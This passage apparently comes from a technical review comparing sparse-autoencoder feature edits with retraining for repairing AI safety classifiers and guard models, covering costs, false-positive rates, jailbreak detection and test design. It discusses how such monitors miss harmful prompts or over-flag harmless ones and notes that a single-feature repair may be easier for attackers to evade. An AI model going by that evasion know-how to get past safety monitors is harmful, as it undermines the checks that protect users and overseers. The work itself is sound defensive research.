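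On financial prompts, probes on Llama-3.2-3B had an average F1 of 0.990, compared with 0.875 for the best ready-made guard tested. On ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle machine-generated hate speech, the figures were 0.744 and 0.668. The comparison favours the probes because each was trained on prompts from the dataset used to test it. But an engineer who has collected a few hundred errors has the same advantage, and can add them to the training data and refit the probe.

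Retraining a larger classifier can be limited to some of its layers. Cunningham and colleagues copied the last layer of a large chat model and trained only the copy to detect requests about biological weapons. The chat model kept its own last layer, so its replies could not change. Training took a single pass through about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The resulting classifier detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the chat model's size, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

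They also tested a cheap monitor that screens every prompt and sends only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. If f is the share of harmless prompts that the monitor sends on, the running cost is

total cost = cost of monitor + f × cost of expensive classifier

Suppose a probe monitors every prompt using 0.1% of the chat model's computation, and sends 5% of harmless prompts to a second classifier as large as the chat model. Screening harmless prompts then takes 5.1% of the chat model's computation on average. In tests, the best monitors reduced computation more than tenfold with little loss of detection. The second classifier can correct the monitor's false positives, but it never receives the harmful prompts that the monitor fails to flag. Those misses have to be corrected in the monitor, which takes the least computation to refit.

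A fine-tuned guard takes more work to build. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained LR-Guard, a guard based on Llama-3.1-8B, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, over three passes through the data. The method also needs a teacher, a second guard already trained on the same data. They built three versions, each from a different dataset, and tested every version on all three datasets. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

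| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

The version trained on ToxicChat beat the other two on that dataset by more than 13 points, so training on the right examples can make a large difference. But it scored 15 points lower on WildGuardMix than the version trained on WildGuardMix. An engineer who retrains a guard on a narrow set of errors risks a similar loss, and would normally include the original data to limit it. The table doesn't measure that loss directly, because Islam and colleagues trained three separate guards instead of retraining one. F1 also combines missed harm with false alarms, so these scores don't show how often LR-Guard would flag a question about killing a Python process.

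### What a feature repair costs

Before anyone can repair a classifier by changing a number in its features, someone has to train an SAE and work out what those features respond to. Claims that feature methods take few resources often count only the last step, changing the number.

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released 544 SAEs, two for each layer of seven Qwen models. Each SAE for Qwen3-8B has about 537 million weights, because each of its roughly 65,000 features has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 4,096 numbers. An adapter like LR-Guard's has about 42 million weights, and a linear probe on the same activations has 4,097. Weight count is only a rough guide to the compute needed for training, which also depends on how much text the engineer uses. Still, training an SAE to avoid refitting a probe would take far more compute than it saves.

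The cost looks better if one SAE serves many repairs. Let S be the cost of the SAE, R the cost of retraining the classifier once, and r the cost of finding and making one feature repair. The SAE pays for itself after

n = S / (R − r)

repairs. If S is 400 hours of computing, R is 10 and r is 2, the engineer needs 50 repairs to break even. For a linear probe, R is likely to be smaller than r, so the SAE never pays for itself. Replacing the guard may also mean training a new SAE, and then the count starts again.

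A public SAE brings S close to zero. Fang and colleagues call NExT-Guard training-free because, they argue, a guard can use an SAE that other researchers trained on the base model the guard was fine-tuned from. But they tested it with an SAE they trained on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen itself, so their main results are weak evidence that a borrowed SAE would do as well. An engineer who wants to borrow one can start by measuring how accurately it reconstructs the guard's activations.

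Naming features adds to r. An engineer who names only the 50 features shortlisted by attribution can read the examples in an afternoon. Naming all 65,000 requires a language model, and even the best automatic descriptions from Weng and colleagues predicted only a small part of a feature's activity.

Feature methods also need labels. The Qwen Team first used 4,000 labelled examples in each of 13 languages to find features for toxic text, then found that 400 per language gave about 99% of the performance, averaged over the languages. That is close to the 600 examples Ermellino and colleagues used to train a probe and choose its layer. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it doesn't suggest that finding features takes far fewer labels than training a probe.

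Feature repair can have a larger advantage over retraining when the engineer can't get the examples that retraining would need. SHIFT, for instance, needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors, whereas ordinary retraining would have. A safety team might lack such examples for a new kind of attack, or for private messages that reviewers aren't allowed to read. The team would still need some examples to check that the repair had worked.

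### Side by side

| | Feature repair | Refitting a linear probe | Fine-tuning a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Tens to hundreds, to find the feature | Hundreds | Usually thousands |
| Computation | Little per repair, once an SAE exists | Seconds | Hours |
| How to undo it | Restore one setting | Restore the old weights | Restore the old weights or adapter |
| Verdicts it can change | In a linear probe, only those on prompts where the feature is active | Any | Any |
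| What a reviewer can inspect | The feature's examples and the size of the edit | The new data and the change in each weight | The new data and the test results |

Editing a feature instead of retraining reduces computation more than it reduces deployment time, because every kind of repair needs the same tests. If training takes six hours and testing takes two days, an instant edit cuts the total from 54 hours to 48. A feature edit could help more in an emergency, when an operator is willing to deploy first and test later. But so could changing the classifier's threshold, which doesn't require finding a feature.

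Feature repairs are easier to undo than retraining only once there have been several repairs. After a single retraining, an operator who has kept the old weights can simply reload them. But suppose an engineer has edited five features of a linear probe and the third edit turns out to be a mistake. Restoring that one weight removes exactly that edit's effect on every score and leaves the other four edits in place. If the engineer had retrained the probe five times instead, removing the third batch of examples would mean fitting the probe again without them.

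The strongest case for feature repair is that a reviewer can check which verdicts it could change. If the classifier is a linear probe on SAE features, a repair to one feature can only change verdicts on prompts where that feature is active, and the engineer can list every such prompt in the logs. A retrained classifier can disagree with the old one on many prompts even when their overall accuracy is the same, and the engineer has to run both to find out which prompts those are. Feature repair mostly loses this advantage in a guard with many layers after the edit, where changing one feature usually changes others.

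A trained guard can offer a different kind of inspection. LR-Guard's second adapter can write an argument that the prompt is harmless, an argument that it is harmful, and a comparison of the two. Islam and colleagues report that these texts closely resemble the teacher's reasoning. However, the guard generates them after its verdict and never uses them to reach it, so a reviewer who disagrees with an argument can't change the guard's next decision by editing the text.

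### Detectors built from features

Some researchers have built detectors whose rules consist of SAE features. An engineer can repair such a detector by editing its rules, without working out how later layers will respond.

The simplest of these is the Qwen Team's toxicity detector. For each feature f, it starts with the difference

Δ_f = (share of toxic texts on which f is active) − (share of clean texts on which f is active)

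and selects up to ten features with the largest values. It then flags a text if any selected feature is active on any token. There are no weights to fit.

An engineer can calculate the effect of editing this rule from stored activations, without running the language model again. Removing a feature changes the verdict only on texts where it is the only active feature in the rule, and only from flagged to passed. If a feature is the only trigger for 40 harmless texts and 15 toxic ones, removing it corrects 40 false positives but loses 15 correct detections. Adding a feature can change verdicts only from passed to flagged.

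On English text, the detector reached an F1 above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. That score comes from the layer that did best on the test texts, although a simple rule for choosing the layer in advance usually came close. With 500 toxic and 500 clean test texts, an F1 of 0.90 could mean a false-positive rate anywhere from 0 to 22%. The reported results don't include the most important comparison here, which is with an ordinary probe trained on the same 4,000 examples.

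The English features worked fairly well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. Combining the best feature from each of several layers tended to help most in languages where a single layer did poorly. Combining layers resembles a repair for false negatives, since it adds features to a rule that misses too much. But it was part of designing the detector, and the Qwen Team describe the improvement as a gain in F1, which doesn't show how many more clean texts the larger rule flagged.

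NExT-Guard replaces the yes-or-no rule with a weighted sum. Its risk score at token t is

c_t = Σ s_j z_j,t

where s_j measures how well feature j separates unsafe from safe texts. Removing a feature lowers the score by exactly s_j z_j,t, so an engineer can see which term pushed a harmless reply over the threshold and at which word.

Fang and colleagues also compared this score with guards other than the one it was built from. Its average F1 was 2.2 points above the best other guard on prompts, WildGuard, and 6.3 points above the best on replies. The lead on prompts is about as large as the uncertainty they report for a single dataset. One of the prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests, contains only clearly harmful requests, so a detector could score perfectly on it by flagging everything. Fang and colleagues don't report false-positive rates.

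Moving from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1 by about 20 points on average. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on 10,000 features did no better than the weighted sum of 32. Fang and colleagues say that NExT-Guard can adapt immediately to new threats because it doesn't depend on retraining. That is plausible, since changing the rule takes no training, but their experiments don't include a new threat or a corrected error.

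Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, built human-readable logical rules from SAE features. They trained the SAE on first-layer activations of Llama-3.2-1B from 1,500 harmful prompts. Only 473 of its 8,192 features were active often enough to be useful, and 339 of those responded to formatting or filler, which left 134 for the rules. One of the 339 responded mainly to the word "here", which appeared in the opening phrase that the researchers had added to every prompt.

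The test used 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Under the feature rules, a feature was active when it exceeded its average by 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations.

| Rule or classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Feature activations add up to at least 8 | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 features active on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
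| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 39.2% | 0% |

The best rule caught twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard but flagged 54 of the 250 harmless ones. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would block 216,000 of them. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that their rules outperform the trained guard, but they compare the two at very different false-positive rates. A lower threshold might have let Llama Guard catch more harmful prompts while still flagging far fewer harmless ones than the rule did. Aswal and Hudelot also searched over many settings for each rule and don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing them, so the reported results may be optimistic.

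An engineer can read these rules but would find them hard to repair. Of the 134 features, 131 responded strongly to prompts about illegal and dangerous activities, and every one responded to several categories of harm. If eight such features flag a harmless prompt, their descriptions give an engineer little basis for choosing which to remove. The researchers trained the SAE only on harmful prompts and selected features that had a recognisable meaning, so nothing in the procedure favoured features that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

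### Using features to choose training data

An engineer can also use features to diagnose a problem and then fix it by retraining. Smith and colleagues did this by hand when they noticed a question-mark feature and cleaned their dataset. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated a related idea in *Less is Enough*, using an SAE to identify what the training data lack.

1. Run the existing training data and a large collection of relevant text through an SAE. List the task-related features that are active somewhere in the collection but nowhere in the training data.
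2. For each missing feature, have a language model write a few examples from the feature's description. Choose one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
3. Show the language model this pair, ask for more examples, and keep those that activate the feature strongly enough.
4. Fine-tune the classifier on the examples that remain.

One missing feature responded to questions about whom to rob or burgle. The examples written for it included a request for advice on what to steal from a rich neighbour.

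Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the new examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve for toxicity detection from 39.0% to 62.6%. Fine-tuning on the full human-labelled dataset gave 49.6%, and the best of seven other methods for generating data gave 58.8%. On this measure, random guessing scores the share of toxic texts in the test set.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. In a separate comparison of model families, the same Llama model started from the same 39.0% but reached only 49.1%, about the same as with the human-labelled data. The settings presumably differed between the two experiments. In the same comparison, examples generated from Llama's features also helped other models. Mistral-7B rose from 27.7% to 47.2% and Qwen2-7B from 51.4% to 68.2%. An operator might therefore be able to train a guard on examples generated with another model's SAE, without training a new SAE.

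Li and colleagues also varied how many of the missing features the new data covered, while keeping the number of examples fixed at 200. Performance rose as coverage increased from 30% to 100%, which supports their claim that the choice of examples matters, not just the number.

*Qwen-Scope* used a similar method to teach a chat model when to refuse. The researchers generated harmful and harmless prompts for features that the safety data had missed, including versions disguised as jailbreaks. They kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature.

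| Safety examples used in training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 generated without features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.0% |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 generated from features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 ordinary | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Training on 8,000 feature-guided examples gave nearly the same accuracy as training on 120,000 ordinary ones. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless prompts, while slightly more attacks succeeded. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a general shift towards answering, similar to the effect of changing a classifier's threshold. The result also comes from a chat model's refusals, so a safety classifier trained the same way might not improve as much.

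Both methods look for gaps in the data instead of starting from known errors, but an engineer debugging a guard could adapt them. If attribution shows that a violence feature causes false positives on programming questions, the engineer could generate harmless programming questions, keep those that activate the feature, and add them to the training data. The guard would then learn when to discount the feature instead of losing it. This still requires retraining, but it doesn't depend on one edit having the right effect in every context.

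### A head-to-head test

A direct test would apply both approaches to the same errors in the same safety classifier. The studies of feature-based detectors compare finished detectors, not repairs. Fomin tried zeroing features and several kinds of retraining, but not with new examples of a particular error. The profession classifier comes closest, because Marks and colleagues compared ablation with training on balanced data, and ablation alone did worse on both of their models. A similar test for harm detection would need at least four versions of the classifier:

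- the original with a new threshold;
- the original with a feature repair;
- a version retrained with the labelled errors added to its data;
- a version retrained with examples generated from the feature diagnosis.

The researchers should choose the classes of error before anyone looks at the features. Otherwise they may pick errors that happen to have a convenient feature. If they can't find a feature for a class, they should count it as a failed repair. Testing twenty classes would give a much better idea of how often each approach works than studying one case carefully.

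The researchers should give every version the same number of labelled errors and repeat the test with, say, 25, 100, 400 and 1,600. Feature repair might do better with 25 examples, because retraining on so few is likely to overfit, while retraining might do better with 1,600. Engineers could choose between the methods by checking whether they have more or fewer examples than the number at which retraining starts to do better. The researchers should also retrain with several random seeds, since a single run could do unusually well by chance.

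A team comparing a feature repair with retraining would then set each version's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, and count how many errors each version corrects and introduces on new prompts. XSTest is a natural choice for measuring false positives caused by violent words, but it has only 250 harmless prompts. If the two versions disagree on 5% of them, the result depends on 12 or 13 prompts. Even with 100 disagreements, one version would have to be right on at least 61 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test therefore needs many more harmless prompts of this kind, along with harmful prompts that use the same words. It should also give attackers equal time to get past each version, because a repair that relies on one feature may be easier to evade.

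Finally, the researchers should record computing time, labelling time and the hours people spend reading features. They should report the resources used to train the SAE both in full, for operators who have to train one, and divided among the repairs, for operators who reuse one. Running the test on both a probe and a guard would show whether feature repair is worthwhile for each. Refitting a probe takes so little computation that feature repair is worthwhile there only if it breaks fewer correct decisions or works with fewer examples. On a guard, feature repair could be worthwhile even with slightly worse results if it saves enough computation.

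## What can feature-level debugging prove about a classifier?

Suppose a violence feature is active whenever a classifier wrongly flags "kill a Python process". That alone doesn't show that the feature caused the errors or that changing it would correct them. The table lists the claims an engineer might make about such a feature, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
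|---|---|---|
| The feature accompanies the error | It is more active on the errors than on similar prompts that the classifier gets right | It may not affect the score |
| It contributed to the score | Its weight times its activity in a linear probe, or a patching test in a guard | The contribution may be too small to matter |
| Removing it reverses this decision | A rerun without the feature | Removing many other features might do the same |
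| Changing it corrects this class of errors | Corrected and broken counts on new prompts, compared with random changes and a new threshold | The repair may fail on other wording or under attack |
| No similar fault remains | The right verdict on every prompt the classifier could receive | – |

Showing that a hazard can be detected in a model's activations doesn't show that changing its features will correct its output, so each claim needs its own experiment. In the medical triage study, for example, a probe detected hazards in Qwen's activations that its replies missed, but clamping hazard-related features corrected none of the misses.

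A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right either. In the invented three-feature classifier, the violent verb contributed most of the false positive's score, but changing the weight on computing commands corrected the error.

### A five-stage method

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a method for getting from the weaker claims to the stronger ones:

1. Probe design: decide before collecting data what to look for, and which results would indicate a cause rather than a correlation.
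2. Feature extraction: find candidate features with an SAE or another method.
3. Causal validation: ablate, patch or steer the candidates and measure how the output changes.
4. Robustness testing: repeat the measurements on reworded prompts and new content.
5. Deployment integration: use the features as monitors alongside other safeguards, and measure their error rates and costs.

Munigety tried all five stages on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. The model's margin, its score for the right name minus its score for the other name, averaged about 3.7.

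For each of the 16 names, an SAE with 1,024 features had at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the answer. Ablating one of these features lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts with that answer and barely affected other prompts. The features therefore contributed to the output, but GPT-2 still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts with 15 of them ablated at once.

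The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems for Munigety's conclusion that the network has redundant ways of doing the task, because each feature matters mainly for one name. The ten features tested individually belong to ten of the 16 names. If each name is the answer equally often, ablating all ten should lower the average margin by 10/16 × 0.67, or 0.42, which is close to the measured fall of 0.39. So the test removed about one relevant feature from most prompts. It shows that this feature accounts for less than a fifth of the margin, but not what would happen if an engineer removed every feature that represents the name.

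The features that best distinguished the right answer weren't always the most influential. The feature for Sid was over 300 times as active when Sid was the answer as when he was the other person, but ablating it lowered the margin by only 0.34. The feature for Jane was only 19 times as active, but ablating it lowered the margin by 1.16. Across the ten features, the correlation between this activity ratio and the effect of ablation was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so it's weak evidence that highly selective features generally matter less.

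The robustness tests matter most for repairs. When Munigety reworded the sentences ("it was Tom who handed a book to"), the features were nearly as active as before, but ablating them lowered the margin by only 0.42. Munigety calls this a fall of more than half from 0.89, but the earlier test of the same features gave 0.67, which would make the fall 37%. Either way, an engineer can't assume a repair will work on a reworded prompt just because the feature is still active there. With new names, such as Anna and Mark, three features outside the original ten were the most active. An engineer who had repaired only the original ten would have missed them.

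The deployment stage is less convincing. Munigety estimates that using the features as monitors would save 99.1% of the cost of the model's errors, given assumed costs for missed errors and false alarms. But the estimate treats detecting a name as detecting a mistake. The monitors were tested on whether they could detect which name was the answer, and GPT-2 got every prompt in the baseline test right.

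### How much of the decision do the features capture?

The 15 name features explain 31% of the variance in the activations that Munigety studied, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. But these percentages don't measure how much the features affect the decision, because activations can vary a lot in directions that don't affect the output.

For a linear probe on raw activations, an engineer can calculate the features' share of the score exactly. Replacing h with the SAE's sum gives

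s = Σ z_j (w·d_j) + w·e + (w·b_dec + b)

The first term comes from the features, the second from the SAE's error, and the last is a constant. Suppose the features contribute 2.5 to a harmless prompt's log-odds, the error contributes 1.5 and the constant is −3.0. The total is 1.0, so the probe flags the prompt. Without the error term the total would be −0.5, and the probe would pass it. A list of features can't fully explain this false positive, because it omits the error term, which changes the verdict.

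Comparing probes on SAE features with probes on raw activations gives an indirect measure of what the features miss. In the largest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary kinds of probe improved results when they chose the best method for each task on validation data. They chose the SAE probe for 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the type of prompt changed.

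The result depends partly on which tokens each probe uses. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both used only the last token, the SAE probes outperformed the ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each feature's maximum over the whole prompt, they did so on 19.6% of the datasets tested. Their share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use the whole prompt too.

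The main result in favour of SAE features comes from *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested them on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. The SAE classifiers had macro F1 scores above 0.8 and often beat probes on raw activations. But they used features summed over all tokens, while the raw probes used only the last token, so some of the advantage may come from using more of the prompt. The scores also came from cross-validation within the same datasets, which Fomin found too optimistic, and the paper left tests on new domains to future work.

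Even within their own results, the advantage depends on the measure. In the multilingual tests, using all the SAE features gave the highest individual scores, but selecting a few features by their difference in average activity gave higher average scores with less variation.

The Google DeepMind study bears more directly on harmful intent, and its results were unfavourable. Smith and colleagues had expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data. But a probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did worse than an ordinary probe on prompts from other sources. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. In March 2025, partly because of these results, the team announced it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

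Rahman found the largest disadvantage, but the SAE probe's AUC of 0.477 on Llama-3.1-8B is below chance, so reversing all its scores would raise the AUC to 0.523. If the SAE had only lost the evidence of harm, the AUC should be close to 0.5. A lower value could be random variation, a pattern that reversed between the training and test data, or a mistake in the setup. SAE features on this model probably do contain useful evidence, since Fomin's SAE probe had an AUC of 0.838 on datasets left out of training.

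Rahman also trained probes on raw activations and SAE features together, and reports that they recovered 88% to 106% of the raw probe's performance. These probes had all the information in the raw activations, so lost information can't explain the cases below 100%. Overfitting is a likelier explanation, because the SAE features add many more inputs. It could also explain part of the gap between SAE probes and raw ones.

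### Explaining one classifier with another

Rahman's InterpGuard detects jailbreaks with a probe on raw activations and explains them with SAE features. The probe had an AUC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets left out of training.

However, the explanation may describe a different classifier from the one that made the decision. Rahman's account of the performance gap makes this more likely. If raw probes do better because the SAE discards evidence of harm, that evidence influences the raw probe's decisions but can't appear in a list of SAE features. Two prompts could have identical SAE features, and therefore identical explanations, but be classified differently because their error terms differ.

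In Fomin's setup, the main raw probe on Llama-3.1-8B uses layer 31, while the SAE features come from layer 27, the deepest layer with a public SAE. Fomin uses the features to explain a probe trained on those features, which is consistent. But an operator who deployed the more accurate raw probe and used the SAE probe's explanations would be explaining the raw probe's decisions with a different classifier at a different layer.

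The two classifiers can agree on most prompts and still disagree on the ones the raw probe gets wrong. Suppose they agree on 950 of 1,000 prompts, and the raw probe makes 40 errors. All 40 could be among the 50 prompts on which they disagree. The explanations would then be most misleading on the prompts an engineer wants to debug, so agreement on the errors needs to be measured separately.

It's better to explain the raw probe's score, using the breakdown above and an SAE trained on the same layer. If w·e is large enough to change the verdict, developers should report that the features don't account for the verdict. Ablating a listed feature and rerunning the raw probe then shows whether that feature affected the actual decision.

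### What a feature's name can hide

Even when a feature affected the decision, its description may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An engineer relying on descriptions to find features about Italy would have skipped it.

A name can also be accurate but too broad. Another feature, named "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A repair that relied on this feature would work only in some languages, although its name doesn't indicate this.

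Steering a model with its features can work even when the features' descriptions give the wrong explanation for why. Assogba and colleagues defended chat models against jailbreaks using features with descriptions such as "freedom of speech" and "healthy drinks", but the features' similar activity suggested that many of them responded to position in the text. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeated the feature selection on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found that 21 of the 25 selected features were positional. Steering with those 21 substantially improved the defence against a new kind of jailbreak, while steering with the four that depended on content did almost nothing.

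*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which some of the weights had to stay at or near their random starting values. On a test of how well descriptions matched the features' activity, the constrained SAEs scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. On a test of precise edits to the model's knowledge, the constrained SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. A convincing feature name and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

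One of these SAE designs had considerably more room to learn than "close to random" suggests. Each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start. An engineer can use a feature whose origin is uncertain if the corrected and broken counts on new prompts are good, but the uncertainty makes it less clear why the repair works.

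### Faults that nobody was looking for

Feature analysis alone can't show that a classifier repaired for one class of errors has no similar faults, partly because it can examine only the features that the SAE contains. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones. Real activations may be easier to separate, but a feature for a rare kind of attack is the sort that an SAE is likely to miss.

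Fomin also cites work by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) showing that inspecting SAE features one at a time can lead to wrong labels, because pairs of features interact. Suppose a guard wrongly flags a harmless prompt with log-odds of 2.0. Removing feature A or feature B alone lowers the log-odds to 1.5, but removing both lowers them to −1.5. The separate effects add up to only 1.0, while the joint effect is 3.5, so testing each feature alone wouldn't reveal that the pair causes the false positive. An engineer could test all 1,225 pairs among 50 shortlisted features, but an SAE with 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, before counting larger groups.

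A linear probe avoids this problem at its final step, because the features' contributions to its log-odds add up and the engineer can inspect every weight. But what activates each feature still depends on the whole chat model beneath the probe, and nobody can list every prompt that might activate a harmful combination of features.

People may also overlook a shortcut that they don't already suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation on image classifiers with planted shortcuts, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children of a certain age. The explanations highlighted important parts of the image, measured the influence of named concepts, or found the training examples that mattered most. They could often reveal a visible shortcut when the researchers knew about it and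 tested for it, but were much less useful when the shortcut was unknown or hard to see, such as a blurred background. Highlighting also raised false alarms by marking the planted tag in classifiers that didn't rely on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. A rating of 3 indicates uncertainty rather than discovery of the fault, but the explanations were of some use, since two of the three kinds produced a lower median for the faulty classifier than for a sound one. Among people who were warned, only the explanations based on named concepts led them to reject the faulty classifier, with a median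 of 2.

These results come from images and older methods, so they may not apply to SAE features. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts. SAEs have an advantage here because nobody has to name a concept before searching for it. Smith and colleagues weren't looking for question marks when they found that feature. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature could distinguish AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in their dataset more often ended with a full stop. They also found this fault with an ordinary probe, by looking at which tokens activated the probe most.

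Finding an unexpected shortcut shows that the search can find shortcuts, but not that it has found them all. Testing has a similar limit, since even 300 tests without an error can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. At most, an engineer can justify claiming that errors of a stated kind are probably below a stated rate on a stated kind of traffic. Publishing a list of the remaining shortcuts may help attackers choose what to add to their prompts.

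### When the label or the policy is at fault

All of these claims assume that the classifier's verdict was wrong. Sometimes the label is wrong instead, as with the benchmark entry that marks a request for a hit man as safe. This matters more as classifiers get better. Suppose 50 labels in a set of 1,000 prompts are wrong, and the classifier makes 30 real errors on other prompts. If it gives the right verdict on the 50 mislabelled prompts, it will appear to make 80 errors, 50 of which an engineer shouldn't correct.

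Features can help to find wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues studied CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and found an SAE feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the label did look ungrammatical. The researchers then used three language models to label 1,000 sentences, and the majority answer differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the language models probably made some mistakes. An ordinary probe also pointed to mislabelled sentences, although the SAE feature did better on them. Disagreement between a feature and a label is a good reason to check the label, but it doesn't show which is right.

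Careful reviewers may disagree about whether a prompt is harmful, even after checking. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy concept that depends on the values of the people who label the data or write their instructions. For example, a novelist might ask how a character could poison someone without being caught. One operator may want to allow this as fiction, while another may want to block any usable detail. An engineer can find the features for fiction and poison and measure their contributions exactly, but those measurements don't determine which policy is right.

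Before repairing anything, the engineer should have at least two reviewers judge each apparent error against the written policy, without seeing the classifier's verdict. If they agree that the label is wrong, the engineer should correct it. If they disagree because the policy is unclear, the operator has to decide what the policy should be. Llama Guard reads the policy as part of its input, so rewriting that text may also change its verdict without any change to its features or weights.
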